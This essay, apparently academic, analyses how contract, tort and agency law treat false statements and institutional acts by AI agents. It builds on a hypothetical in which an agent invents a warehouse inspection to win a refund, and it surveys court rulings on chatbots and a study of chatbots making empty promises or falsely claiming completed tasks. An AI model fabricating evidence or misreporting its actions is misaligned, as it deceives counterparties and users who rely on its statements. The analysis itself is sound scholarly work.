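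The false statement must also have influenced the clerk, though it needn't have been her only reason for paying. If she approved the refund because of a photograph and never read the sentence about the warehouse, the supplier can't base a claim on that sentence. The insurer may find reliance harder to prove if software processed its claim form, because a fraud claim requires that the statement induced someone to act, as Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* explains in connection with a Danish tax fraud.

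If the pallets arrived in good condition, the supplier has lost the amount of the refund. If they were crushed, the supplier probably owed the refund anyway and has lost little or nothing, even though the inspection was made up.

Whether the author of the statement believed it matters only when a court considers how much the speaker was at fault. English law distinguishes innocent, negligent and fraudulent misrepresentation by that fault.

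### When nobody is at fault

A misrepresentation is *innocent* if the person who made it honestly believed it and had reasonable grounds for doing so. The other party may still be able to *rescind* the contract, which means undoing it and having each side return what it received. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor selling his house and a share in his practice overstated what the practice earned. The Court of Appeal let the buyer out of the contract without requiring proof that the seller had known the figure was wrong, even though the buyer could have discovered the error from papers he was shown but didn't study. The judge Sir George Jessel reasoned that someone who has obtained a contract by a false statement can't insist on keeping it once he learns the truth, even if he made the statement honestly.

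The reasoning carries over easily to software because it depends on what the firm gained and how. The firm's state of mind matters only once it learns that nobody checked. If the supplier agreed to pay in return for the firm dropping its complaint, that settlement was a contract, assuming the two agents' exchange could form one, and the supplier could ask a court to undo it. If the supplier paid what it thought it already owed, there is no new contract to undo, but it could try to reclaim the refund as money paid by mistake, which doesn't require fault in the recipient either.

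A supplier that learns the truth and carries on with the settlement may lose the right to rescind it, and under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 a court can award damages instead where the misrepresentation wasn't fraudulent. But rescission doesn't require anyone at the firm to have lied, been careless or even known that the email existed.

### When somebody was careless

Until the 1960s, English courts seldom awarded damages for careless words that caused only financial loss. That changed with *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency asked about a client's finances and received a favourable reply from the client's bank. The agency lost money when the client failed. The House of Lords held that someone who gives information can owe a duty to take care over it if he has assumed responsibility towards the person relying on it. The agency still lost its case, because the bank had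 said that it gave the reference "without responsibility".

Under section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, people who supply false information to guide others in business are liable for financial loss if they failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information and the others justifiably relied on it. The supplier must have been acting in the course of business or have had a financial interest in the transaction. The firm had such an interest because it wanted a refund, but some American courts apply the rule only to those whose business is supplying information.

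The firm may not have owed the supplier a duty of this kind. A customer who complains is pursuing its own interests, and a supplier would normally expect it to. On the other hand, only the firm could see the pallets, and the email cited an inspection as a reason to believe its account. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, thinks the principles for human advisers should apply equally to chatbots, but describes the question as still open in English law.

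Negligence requires that a person or company fell below a reasonable standard of care, but not that anyone lied or held any belief about the particular statement. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group of judges and lawyers, published a non-binding statement on how English private law applies to harm caused by AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that public consultation left the UKJT's position largely unchanged. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the relevant negligence may often lie in how people designed, tested and deployed a system more than in the output itself.

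In the pallet case, a court might therefore look at what happened before the agent wrote anything, including whether the firm tested if the agent invented evidence and whether it could have stopped the agent from mentioning an inspection unless there was a warehouse record. The firm may say that it couldn't have predicted this particular invention. But the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that a harm can be foreseeable even if it is unlikely and nobody could have predicted exactly how it would come about. It also warns that if people expect AI systems to do unexpected things, every harm those systems cause might count as foreseeable. Even then, a defendant that took all reasonable precautions would not be negligent.

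The supplier might do better under the Misrepresentation Act. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that liability for negligent misrepresentation can arise under statute as well as in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Section 2(1) of the Act applies when one party's misrepresentation leads the other into a contract, and the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. The party that made the misrepresentation has to pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement *and did believe it* until the contract was made.

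Nobody at the firm believed that someone had checked with the warehouse, because nobody there had considered the question. The lack of a believing speaker would therefore count against the firm, which would have no belief to prove unless a court found some other way to apply the defence to software. A human employee who had misread a warehouse report could at least try to prove that she believed what she said.

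A disclaimer might help the firm, as it helped the bank in *Hedley Byrne*. But under the Act, a contract term that excludes liability for misrepresentation must pass a test of reasonableness, and a firm that tells a supplier to pay on the basis of an email can't easily also tell the supplier not to rely on the email. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, compares such disclaimers to a carmaker telling drivers not to rely on its brakes because they sometimes fail.

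### Whose statement it is

All of this assumes that the email counts as the firm's statement. In law, a rule of *attribution* counts one party's act or state of mind as another's. When a human employee writes the email, lawyers can choose among several such rules.

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of her work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a client into signing her property over to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable, although the firm knew nothing about the fraud and gained nothing from it.

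*Apparent authority* depends instead on the impression the principal itself has given, so the principal can't rely on limits the outsider didn't know about. A company that gives someone the title of sales manager may have to honour the discounts she offers, even if it privately told her not to offer any.

Neither rule fits software exactly. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by another legal person. An AI system isn't one, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what the system itself does, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary of the UKJT statement. An employer could still be vicariously liable for an employee who used the system wrongfully.

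The law of agency is similarly restricted to persons. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI and agency law* (2025) describes legal agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent needs the legal capacity to act and owes duties to the principal. A human agent who breaks those duties may have to compensate the principal, but a firm can't sue its own software. So an "AI agent" isn't an agent in the legal sense. The American *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

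Some writers want courts to apply agency rules anyway. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them as such. It compares the deployer to a company that hires human writers to produce summaries and is liable for their inaccuracies. MacCarthy similarly proposes that a company should be liable for a chatbot's advice whenever it would be liable for the same advice from a human.

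A court could reach much the same result by treating the software as an instrument. An email the firm sends through its agent would then be the firm's own act, just as a fax would be. Unlike a fax machine, though, the agent generates the wording, and English courts haven't yet decided how much that matters. Enyo Law reports that there is no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal person. The UKJT thinks a company may be liable if it holds a chatbot out as communicating for it, represents that the chatbot's statements are correct, or adopts a particular statement.

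The firm gave its agent an email account in the firm's name and the job of persuading suppliers, which looks like holding out. The clerk had no belief about the authority of any software, but the firm's setup led her to believe that messages from the account came from the firm, and apparent authority protects that kind of belief.

### Rulings on what chatbots told people

Courts have so far mostly considered text on a company's own website. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in the same reply linked to a page saying that the policy didn't apply after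 travel. He bought tickets to Toronto and back and applied in time, but Air Canada refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

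Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. The tribunal member wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a phrase people often quote as the airline's own argument. The member called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all of it.

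The tribunal found that the airline had made a representation and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, without asking whether he had treated the chat as make-believe. The parties implicitly agreed that he hadn't been chatting with an employee, but the tribunal didn't record whether he realised this at the time. If he did, he was in the position of Mallory's typical chatbot user and may have been imagining a speaker.

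*Moffatt* is a weak precedent, though. It was a small claim, Moffatt had no lawyer, and the airline offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked. In a message to other private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal also found a lack of care without identifying anything specific the airline should have done to the chatbot.

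A German court has considered the argument from autonomy more thoroughly. Two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick run a company that offers cosmetic treatments. In April 2025 a user asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered that they were, though neither had completed specialist training. When asked which specialist title they held, it gave one that doesn't exist. A consumer association sued under the law against unfair competition, and in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making such claims.

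The company argued that the chatbot's answers weren't its own commercial acts. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so no human decision lay behind the answers, and that the material given to the chatbot had been accurate. The court replied that a company can act through technical means, as Germany's highest civil court had already held about software that drafts contracts. Although no human had decided on these particular answers, the company had decided to put the chatbot on its site and had real influence over what it wrote. The court inferred this influence from how quickly the company had fixed the problem after the complaint, using an instruction to the chatbot and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist".

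The court also held that the company had committed the wrong itself, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was a third party whose wrongs the company had failed to prevent. The company could not rely on users knowing that chatbots make mistakes. The court thought that many people trust machines more than they trust humans, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it had expected customers to disbelieve it.

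The Hamm ruling was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The order is against the company, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors as the ones responsible. DLA Piper sees both decisions as possible signs that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. That may overstate the Hamm ruling. The consumer association sought an injunction, which doesn't require fault under German law, so the ruling doesn't establish when a company has to pay damages.

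Later that month a Munich court, in LG München I (2026), ruled against Google over the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. Two summaries had linked a publishing company to fraudulent practices. Google said it wasn't asserting the claims, only displaying other people's information. The court found that the summaries had their own structure and included connections that were in none of the linked pages. It issued an interim order forbidding Google from asserting or spreading most of the claims.

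Moffatt and the others went to a website and asked, whereas in the pallet case the firm's agent contacted the supplier's clerk by email. The tribunal's point that a chatbot is part of the company's website doesn't apply to an email. The reasoning in Hamm does apply, because the firm set its agent to work, could change its instructions, and was using it to communicate with a trading partner. If anything, an email sent to a particular person to demand money is easier to treat as the firm's own statement than an answer to whatever a visitor types.

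Lawmakers and regulators have gone further than the courts in addressing AI agents. California's AB 316, a 2025 law, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, as DLA Piper explains. The law would apply to emails as well as chatbots. In the UK, the CMA warns that businesses whose AI agents break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, though consumer law wouldn't help a business such as the supplier.

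### Fraud when no human knew

Fraud is the one kind of misrepresentation that requires a guilty mind. The leading case, *Derry v Peek* (1889), concerned a tramway company whose prospectus said it had the right to use steam power. The company still needed official consent, which the directors thought was a formality, and the authorities refused it for most of the route. The House of Lords held that the directors hadn't committed fraud. A false statement is fraudulent only if the person makes it knowing it is false, without believing it, or recklessly, not caring whether it is true. An honest belief is a defence even if unreasonable. To succeed in a claim for this wrong, called *deceit*, the claimant must also show that the defendant meant someone to rely on the statement.

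If a human employee had invented the warehouse check, she would have known that nobody had checked. She would have committed deceit, and the firm would be vicariously liable, as in *Lloyd v Grace, Smith*. When software writes the same sentence, there may be no fraud. Even if the agent had an internal state rather like knowing that the check never happened, a court wouldn't count it. The Law Commission says that where a claim or offence requires knowledge, what matters is whether the relevant person had it, not whether the AI system did.

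Courts have had a similar difficulty with human agents. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent made favourable statements to the buyers of a bungalow without knowing that it had a history of subsidence. The owner knew about the subsidence but didn't know what the agent was saying. The buyers argued that the owner and his agent, taken together, had knowingly made a false statement. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because neither man had committed fraud himself, and the owner's knowledge couldn't be combined with the agent's statements to establish fraud.

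In the pallet case, the warehouse staff may know that nobody has asked them about the pallets, but they don't know about the email. The manager knows that the agent is pursuing a refund, but not what it has written. If *Armstrong v Strain* applies, combining what they know does not establish fraud. The agent's log, which belongs to the firm, may show that the agent never contacted the warehouse. But if nobody has read the log, it shows at most what the firm *could* have known, which is relevant to negligence.

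The Law Commission discusses a very similar criminal example. A company uses an AI system to write to investors, and the system learns that false statements bring in more money. Nobody at the company reads the messages. The Law Commission thinks it may be hard to show that the company knew of the false statements or was reckless. The company knew that the system was making statements but did not know of any particular one, and the risk of false ones might have seemed remote.

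According to Freshfields, the UKJT thinks that deceit is possible where a developer or user intended an AI to produce false output, or was reckless about its truth, and intended someone to believe it. If the manager had told the agent to say whatever would get the refund, he would probably meet that test without knowing what the agent would say. If the firm had instead already found invented inspections in several of its agent's complaints, and left the agent running because the refunds kept coming, it still wouldn't have known about *this* sentence. But in *Armstrong v Strain* the judges accepted that a principal commits fraud if he deliberately keeps an agent ignorant so that the agent will pass on something false, and a firm that relies on its software to invent evidence seems no less culpable.

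The manager can also commit fraud after the agent has sent the email, by staying silent. A representation made during negotiations normally continues until the other party acts on it. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice gave a true figure for its income, then fell ill and lost most of his patients before the sale. The buyer could rescind because nobody had told him. Similarly, the manager may read the email before the supplier pays, realise that nobody checked, and say nothing so that the refund will go through. He then knows that the statement is false and intends the supplier to rely on it. On Ludwig's account of spokespersons, his silence might count as endorsing the claim.

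Whether the supplier can prove fraud matters in practice. Damages for deceit cover all the loss it directly causes, even if nobody could have foreseen that loss, and a company can't use a contract term to escape liability for its own fraud. So a firm that replaces a dishonest employee with an AI agent may reduce its legal exposure while sending just as many false emails. It may also have a reason not to read what the agent sends. But not reading the emails protects the firm only partly. Courts treat someone who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it as knowing it, and ignorance doesn't protect the firm from rescission or from damages under the Misrepresentation Act.

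The Law Commission points out that a gap in liability isn't necessarily a fault in the law, since nobody is liable for plenty of harms. This seems a reasonable answer if fraud rules exist to punish dishonesty and nobody was dishonest. It is less satisfactory for the supplier, which received the same email a dishonest employee would have sent.

### Deciding who spoke or deciding who pays

Misrepresentation seems like a ready-made model for AI agents' false statements, because a court can find that a firm made one without finding that anyone believed or intended it. The Munich court, following Germany's constitutional court, said that a statement's meaning depends on how an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand it, not on the speaker's private intention or the affected person's own reading. Young writes that traditional principles of misrepresentation depend on human intention and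 agency, which is true of fraud but much less true of the grounds for undoing a contract.

This objective approach has an exception. In *Akerhielm v De Mare* (1959), the Privy Council held that someone accused of fraud can defend himself by showing that he honestly believed the statement as *he* understood it, even if a court would read it differently. A court cannot apply this test to a sentence that no human had understood in any sense before an AI agent sent it.

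A more serious doubt is whether courts are deciding who said something at all. When an employee crashes a delivery van, her employer has to pay even though the employer wasn't driving. Liability for chatbots may work the same way. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* defends liability on the ground that agency doctrine puts the risk of automation on the party best placed to prevent harm to consumers. MacCarthy proposes treating chatbots *as if* they were a company's agents, and he begins by saying that they aren't people. Neither argument requires the company to have told anyone anything.

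Some of the Munich court's reasoning is open to the same reading. The court worried that if Google weren't responsible for the summaries, the publisher would have no one to sue, because the linked websites had never made the claims. That is a good reason to hold Google liable, but it isn't evidence that Google said anything. However, the court also relied on its findings that the summaries went beyond their sources and that only Google could influence how the system worked.

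The idea that courts merely allocate losses also has trouble explaining rescission. Suppose the supplier had agreed to the refund because a passing lorry driver, unconnected with the firm, said he had seen the crushed pallets. If he was wrong, the supplier couldn't normally undo the settlement for misrepresentation unless the firm had known what he said. The supplier would have lost the same amount of money and relied on an equally false statement, but the statement wasn't the firm's. So before a court can rescind for misrepresentation, it has to decide whose statement the email was, and not just who can best afford the loss or prevent the next one. The same is true of section 2(1), which applies to misrepresentations by the other party to the contract.

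*Armstrong v Strain* supports the same conclusion. The buyers lost their fraud claim because no single person had both made the statement and known it was false, not because the estate agent's words could never count as the owner's. Lawyers can therefore attribute a statement to a principal and still deny that the principal was dishonest. By the same reasoning, the firm in the pallet example told the supplier something false without lying.

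But making a representation isn't quite the same as asserting something. By turning up to a film shoot, the Spice Girls represented that they knew of no plan to leave, but it would be a stretch to say that they *asserted* it. Representation in law includes conduct that no philosopher of language would call an assertion, so someone could accept a ruling that the firm had misrepresented the warehouse check and still think that nobody asserted it. Such a ruling would show that the supplier can complain that the firm told it something false before that dispute is settled.

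## Offers, filings and signatures made by AI agents

Suppose the firm's agent and the supplier's agent agree on 14 March as the date for the refund. Their exchange either puts the supplier under a duty to pay by then or fails to. It can't be false in the way the claim about the warehouse is, because it doesn't describe a date that already existed. It is an *institutional act*, meaning one that changes rights or duties because a recognised procedure gives it that effect. Offers, filings and signatures are also institutional acts. They are easier for software to perform than assertions because their effect seldom depends on what anyone believed. Some procedures, however, require a human being to carry them out.

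### Acts that succeed or misfire

Austin began his lectures with utterances of this kind. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain" is placing a bet and not reporting one. Austin called such utterances *performatives*. He thought that they couldn't be true or false but could go wrong in other ways. His conditions for their going right come to roughly this:

1. There is an accepted procedure with a certain effect, and the people and circumstances are the ones it calls for.
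2. Everyone carries out the procedure correctly and completely.
3. Where the procedure calls for certain thoughts or intentions, the participants have them and later behave accordingly.

If the wrong person goes through the procedure, or nobody completes it, the act *misfires* and has no effect. A passer-by who breaks a bottle on a ship's bow and shouts a name hasn't named the ship. If the only fault is that the speaker lacks the right thoughts, Austin calls the act an *abuse*, and it still takes effect. Someone who promises to repay a loan while planning to disappear has still made a promise. Austin thought this was right, because otherwise a bigamist could excuse his "I do" by saying he hadn't inwardly meant it.

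Searle later grouped many of these acts as *declarations*. A successful declaration makes the world match its words, as when an employer says "You're fired" and the employee no longer has a job. Most declarations need an institution and a speaker with the right position in it, but Searle held that the speaker doesn't have to be sincere. Ludwig gives the example of a judge who says "I hereby sentence you to life in prison." In the right setting, saying this is the act of sentencing, and it would work even if the judge privately thought the defendant was innocent.

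Lawyers classify an offer or a filing as void, voidable or binding, rather than as true or false. A void act, such as a contract with a forged signature, never had any effect, and so resembles one of Austin's misfires. A voidable act has effect until someone entitled to cancel it does so. For example, the supplier might cancel a settlement that a misrepresentation led it to accept. An agent can assert and offer in one sentence. If it writes "The pallets are crushed, and we will accept a full refund by 14 March," the first half may be false even though the second is a valid offer.

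Searle noticed that an umpire who calls a player out both makes a claim about what happened and settles the matter for the purposes of the game. Institutions need such acts because disputes about facts have to end. Similarly, an insurer's decision that a loss is covered can rest on a factual error and still oblige the insurer to pay, at least until someone reopens the decision.

Software can arguably perform even the simple cases, because the intention to make a deal can belong to the firms that set up the systems for that purpose. Legislators have taken much the same view. The intention matters if contracts are like chess. Ludwig points out that the rules of chess are *constitutive*, which means that people play chess only by intentionally following them. If two people happened to move pieces in a pattern that matched a legal game, without intending to play anything, they wouldn't have played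 chess. If contracts work the same way, two programs that exchange an "offer" and an "acceptance" make a contract only if someone intends to make one.

### Contracts that nobody read

Most of the relevant US legislation is older than language models. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a template statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, that state's version of section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. The uniform act's drafters had in mind a carmaker whose computer orders parts when stocks run low and a supplier whose computer confirms the order. They held that the intention needed to form a contract comes from how people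 program and use the machines.

The drafters classed an electronic agent as a tool, but they foresaw programs that could learn from experience and even devise new instructions for themselves. If such programs appeared, courts were left to interpret the definition in light of them. So in most of the United States, the refund date could bind the supplier even though no human had seen it, if the exchange met the other requirements for a contract.

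The Act protects people from their own slips more than it protects firms from their software's errors. A person who orders 1,000 items from a website when she meant 100 can cancel the order if the site gave her no chance to correct it, provided she reports the error promptly, returns what she received and has not benefited from it. A firm whose own agent makes the same error has no such right and must rely on its contract or the general law of mistake.

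The United Nations' trade law commission adopted a newer template, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. It has legal force only in states that enact it. It covers systems that behave unpredictably as well as those that always give the same output for the same input. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated output counts as. If they haven't, it counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an output being unexpected isn't enough to change this.

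UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the Model Law that the aim is to find the person most strongly linked to the output. The factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the pallet case, all of these point to the firm. The person needn't have known about the particular output, and a court doesn't have to determine what that person was thinking. The drafters considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when a machine had acted for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone deployed it, but the drafters left the question to judges.

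Under article 8, an optional provision, a party can't rely on an output of the other party's system if the other party couldn't reasonably have expected that output and the relying party knew or should have known this. Suppose the supplier's agent agrees to refund ten times the price of the pallets. The firm could hardly hold the supplier to that, because anyone at the firm who looked at the figure would see that something had gone wrong. But article 8 wouldn't help the firm disown the invented warehouse check. Even if the firm couldn't have expected its agent to invent one, the supplier's clerk had no reason to suspect that it had.

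Article 7 gives priority to what the parties have agreed, so businesses may want standard terms on the subject. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting some, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, for the European Law Institute in collaboration with the UN commission. The May 2026 version was a working draft that the institute had not yet approved.

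### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

Even if a contract can be formed without anyone knowing about it, knowledge may matter when someone wants to undo it. In Singapore, a court may set a contract aside if one party made a fundamental mistake and the other either knew of it, or ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. When programs make a contract overnight, nobody knows about the contract or the mistake at the time.

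The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*. In April 2017, Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, failed to update some of its systems, which left the exchange with very few orders. Its software then began closing the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, and automatically bought ether for them with bitcoin at the best price on offer. That offer came from the trading firm B2C2, whose program was set to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate, when it had too little market data. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

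The majority held that the programs had formed valid contracts, although neither side knew that the trades would happen or on what terms. It relied partly on an English case from 2007, in which insurers were bound by policies that software had issued according to criteria they had set. On the question of mistake, it considered the programmer's state of mind. Both programs were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so what he had been thinking was the best guide to why B2C2's program had offered that price. The court asked whether he had known, or should have known, that no one would accept the price except by mistake, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he set it mainly to protect his firm against unexpected events, and the majority upheld the contracts.

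The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought this test almost impossible to meet. The programmer would have had to foresee the particular breakdown, or believe that *every* trade at that price would be a mistake. Yet on the morning after the trades, the programmer recognised the problem at once and sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known about the trades as they occurred. He would have let Quoine undo them, since no third party had come to depend on them. The majority objected that this gave the parties a final chance to review the deal when they had chosen to trade without one.

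The programmer's knowledge is a poor test when the program is a language model, because no one at the model's developer wrote a rule about refunds for pallets. But the majority also counted what the person running the program learned before the contract formed, and in the pallet case that person would be the manager. If he noticed that the supplier's agent was agreeing to absurd sums and left his own agent running to collect them, his knowledge would count against him under the majority's reasoning. If he noticed nothing, there may be no relevant knowledge to find. Mance's approach works better in that situation because it depends on how people would have reacted to the deal itself and doesn't require anyone to have planned it. It also makes automated deals less certain, which is a drawback for firms that make thousands of them a day.

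The trial judge in *Quoine* said that the law would need to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". But all the judges agreed that the programs could make contracts, and disagreed only about when a party could get out of one.

### Acts that only a person can perform

Some procedures specify which person must act and what she has to do herself. The US patent office lets people use AI to draft documents and generally doesn't require them to disclose it, but its rules on signing are much stricter. Under its *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence Based Tools in Practice* (2024), an AI tool can't sign a filing or insert a person's signature for her. The same rule applies to humans, so a secretary may not type in a lawyer's signature even if the lawyer tells him to. An AI system also can't have an account on the office's filing systems.

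Anyone who presents a paper to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) certifies that what she states from her own knowledge is true, and that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the rest. The USPTO says she must review the paper before she can certify this, and that merely trusting an AI tool's accuracy is not a reasonable inquiry. If a paper breaks the rule, the office can strike it, end the proceedings or refer the practitioner for discipline.

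This certification has the same substance as Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs filings in American federal courts. Rule 11 also requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every written motion, and the court must strike an unsigned motion unless someone promptly corrects the omission. By April 2024 several judges had gone further and issued standing orders requiring filers to certify that they had checked any AI-generated material.

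The signature requirement comes from existing regulations, which the patent office's notice restates without adding any legal force of its own. In November 2025 the office changed its position on who counts as an inventor, when USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) replaced an earlier document that the notice cites. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026), a survey from May, covers that change but mentions no change to the signing rules. If anything, the office has since asked for more from human signatories. According to the USPTO's announcement, applicants and patent owners based abroad have had to use a registered patent practitioner, who must sign their papers, since 20 July 2026.

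Oaths are similar. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows electronic affidavits, but in one of its drafters' examples, where a buyer wants to swear that goods arrived with defects, an official authorised to administer oaths still has to be in the room with her. The firm's agent could draft an affidavit about the pallets, but it couldn't swear one. The Act doesn't cover wills.

In Austin's terms, a patent filing that an agent signs is a misfire, because the wrong party carried out the procedure. A person who signs without reading commits something closer to an abuse, because her signature is valid but she lacks the knowledge it is supposed to show. The rule still makes an identifiable person responsible for checking, and she knows that she may be punished if she doesn't. This partly answers the objection that the rule achieves little because people often sign things unread and an agent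 would make this even easier.

### Three acts in one claim form

The insurer's form in the pallet case has a box to tick, but as far as the agent can tell, no such rule applies to it. When the agent fills in and submits the form, three acts take place that need different treatment.

One is the *filing*, a procedural act by which the agent asks the insurer to consider a claim. It succeeds if the right form arrives through the right channel on behalf of the policyholder. The Model Law would protect it, because article 5 covers the exercise of rights under an existing contract as well as the making of new ones. UNCITRAL gives the example of an insurer's automated rejection of a claim. The filing would therefore count as a claim, and the insurer would have to deal with it, even if the pallets were in perfect condition.

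The *facts stated* in the form are representations, and liability for false ones works much as it does for the email. But a false statement doesn't necessarily invalidate the claim it supports. In *Versloot Dredging* (2016), shipowners claimed on their insurance after an engine room flooded, and their manager falsely told the insurers that the crew had reported hearing an alarm. The UK Supreme Court held that the insurers still had to pay, because the claim was valid without the lie. If the pallets really are crushed, the invented warehouse check may not invalidate the claim either.

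The ticked *declaration*, which might read "I declare that these details are true to the best of my knowledge and belief," is a certification. It is meant partly to make someone answerable for the details and partly to assure the insurer that someone has considered whether they are true.

The "I" in the declaration is hard to identify. The agent is a poor candidate because the declaration is meant to expose its maker to consequences, and the agent probably has nothing to lose. The manager is a person with knowledge and beliefs, but he never saw the form. That leaves the firm. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a signature is a symbol or process that a person adopts with the intention of signing, and "person" includes companies. Its drafters thought that if a company programmed its computer to send purchase orders under its name, the company had signed them. By the same reasoning,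 the tick is the firm's if the firm set up its agent to make claims. The manager asked the agent to deal with the pallets and get a refund, and it is debatable whether that included claiming on the insurance.

If the firm is certifying the details, it has accepted responsibility for them. But the declaration is also a statement of knowledge and belief, and nobody at the firm had any belief about a warehouse check, so the declaration can commit the firm and still be untrue. Whether it is untrue depends on its wording, since "I have checked these details" would be false even if every detail were correct, while "these details are true" is false only if one of them is false.

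The firm can't avoid responsibility by showing that nobody read the form. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to the small print in her order for a cigarette machine, though she had signed it without reading it. People who sign unread documents generally take the risk of what is in them, and a firm that lets software tick its boxes seems to take the same risk. The patent office treats the failure to read as a breach in itself. An insurer could likewise require a named person to log in and confirm the claim. If it accepts ticks from software instead, the firm is answerable for the details, but the insurer has no assurance that anyone has looked at them.

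### Promises that an agent cannot keep

Promises are also performatives, and they are the ones that AI agents make most casually. In the October 2026 paper *Empty Commitments*, Tang and colleagues study chatbots that say things like "I will remind you tomorrow" even though they won't run again until the user writes. They call a promise *empty* if nothing in the agent's tools or setup could carry it out. Such a promise is empty from the moment the agent makes it, so a checker can detect it from a single reply and a description of the setup, without waiting to see whether the agent breaks it.

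The paper's test consists of 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder or a call back. The agents received them in five setups. One had no tools, and one had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one ability to the basic tools: scheduling tasks, keeping a memory between sessions, or passing work to a human team. Only some agents received an explicit description of what they could do between messages. Four small open-weight models produced 23,440 replies, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol produced another 5,860 in a separate run.

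With no tools and no description of their setup, the small models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have already done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. Its rate was lower mostly because it declined or explained how users could get the result themselves. It also labelled all the replies, including its own. Human annotators found that the automatic judge sometimes mistook a polite refusal for an empty promise. When Tang and colleagues counted all such disagreements in the models' favour, the small models' failure rate was still at least 31.5%.

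The failure rate depends heavily on what people ask for. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and models failed on 51.7% of those, compared with 26.2% of the requests drawn from real voice-assistant commands. Requests to remember something for next time failed most often, at 82%.

Giving the small models a scheduler reduced their failures to 14.8%. They still sometimes promised a reminder without using the tool that would have set it, which happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed such a step. The remedies that Tang and colleagues tried had different drawbacks:

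| Remedy | Change in failures, no tools | Effect with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the setup to the model | Down 20.9 points | No fall in failures |
| Instruct it to use the right tool or say no | Down 40.6 points | Down 4.4 points, but 8.8 points more refusals of things it could have done |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite the failures | Down 42.5 points | Down 12.5 points, with 0.8 points more such refusals |

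These figures concern promises to the agent's own user. *Empty Commitments* leaves out text that an agent writes on the user's behalf, such as a drafted email, on the ground that it doesn't commit the agent itself. A promise to a third party is therefore a different case. Suppose the firm's agent writes to the supplier, "We will send the pallets back by Friday," but has no way to book a lorry. The promise is empty if it is treated as the agent's, but the firm could keep it because it has lorries. Nobody at the firm knows about the promise, though, so the agent would have had to create a booking, or at least a task for someone in the warehouse, when it sent the email.

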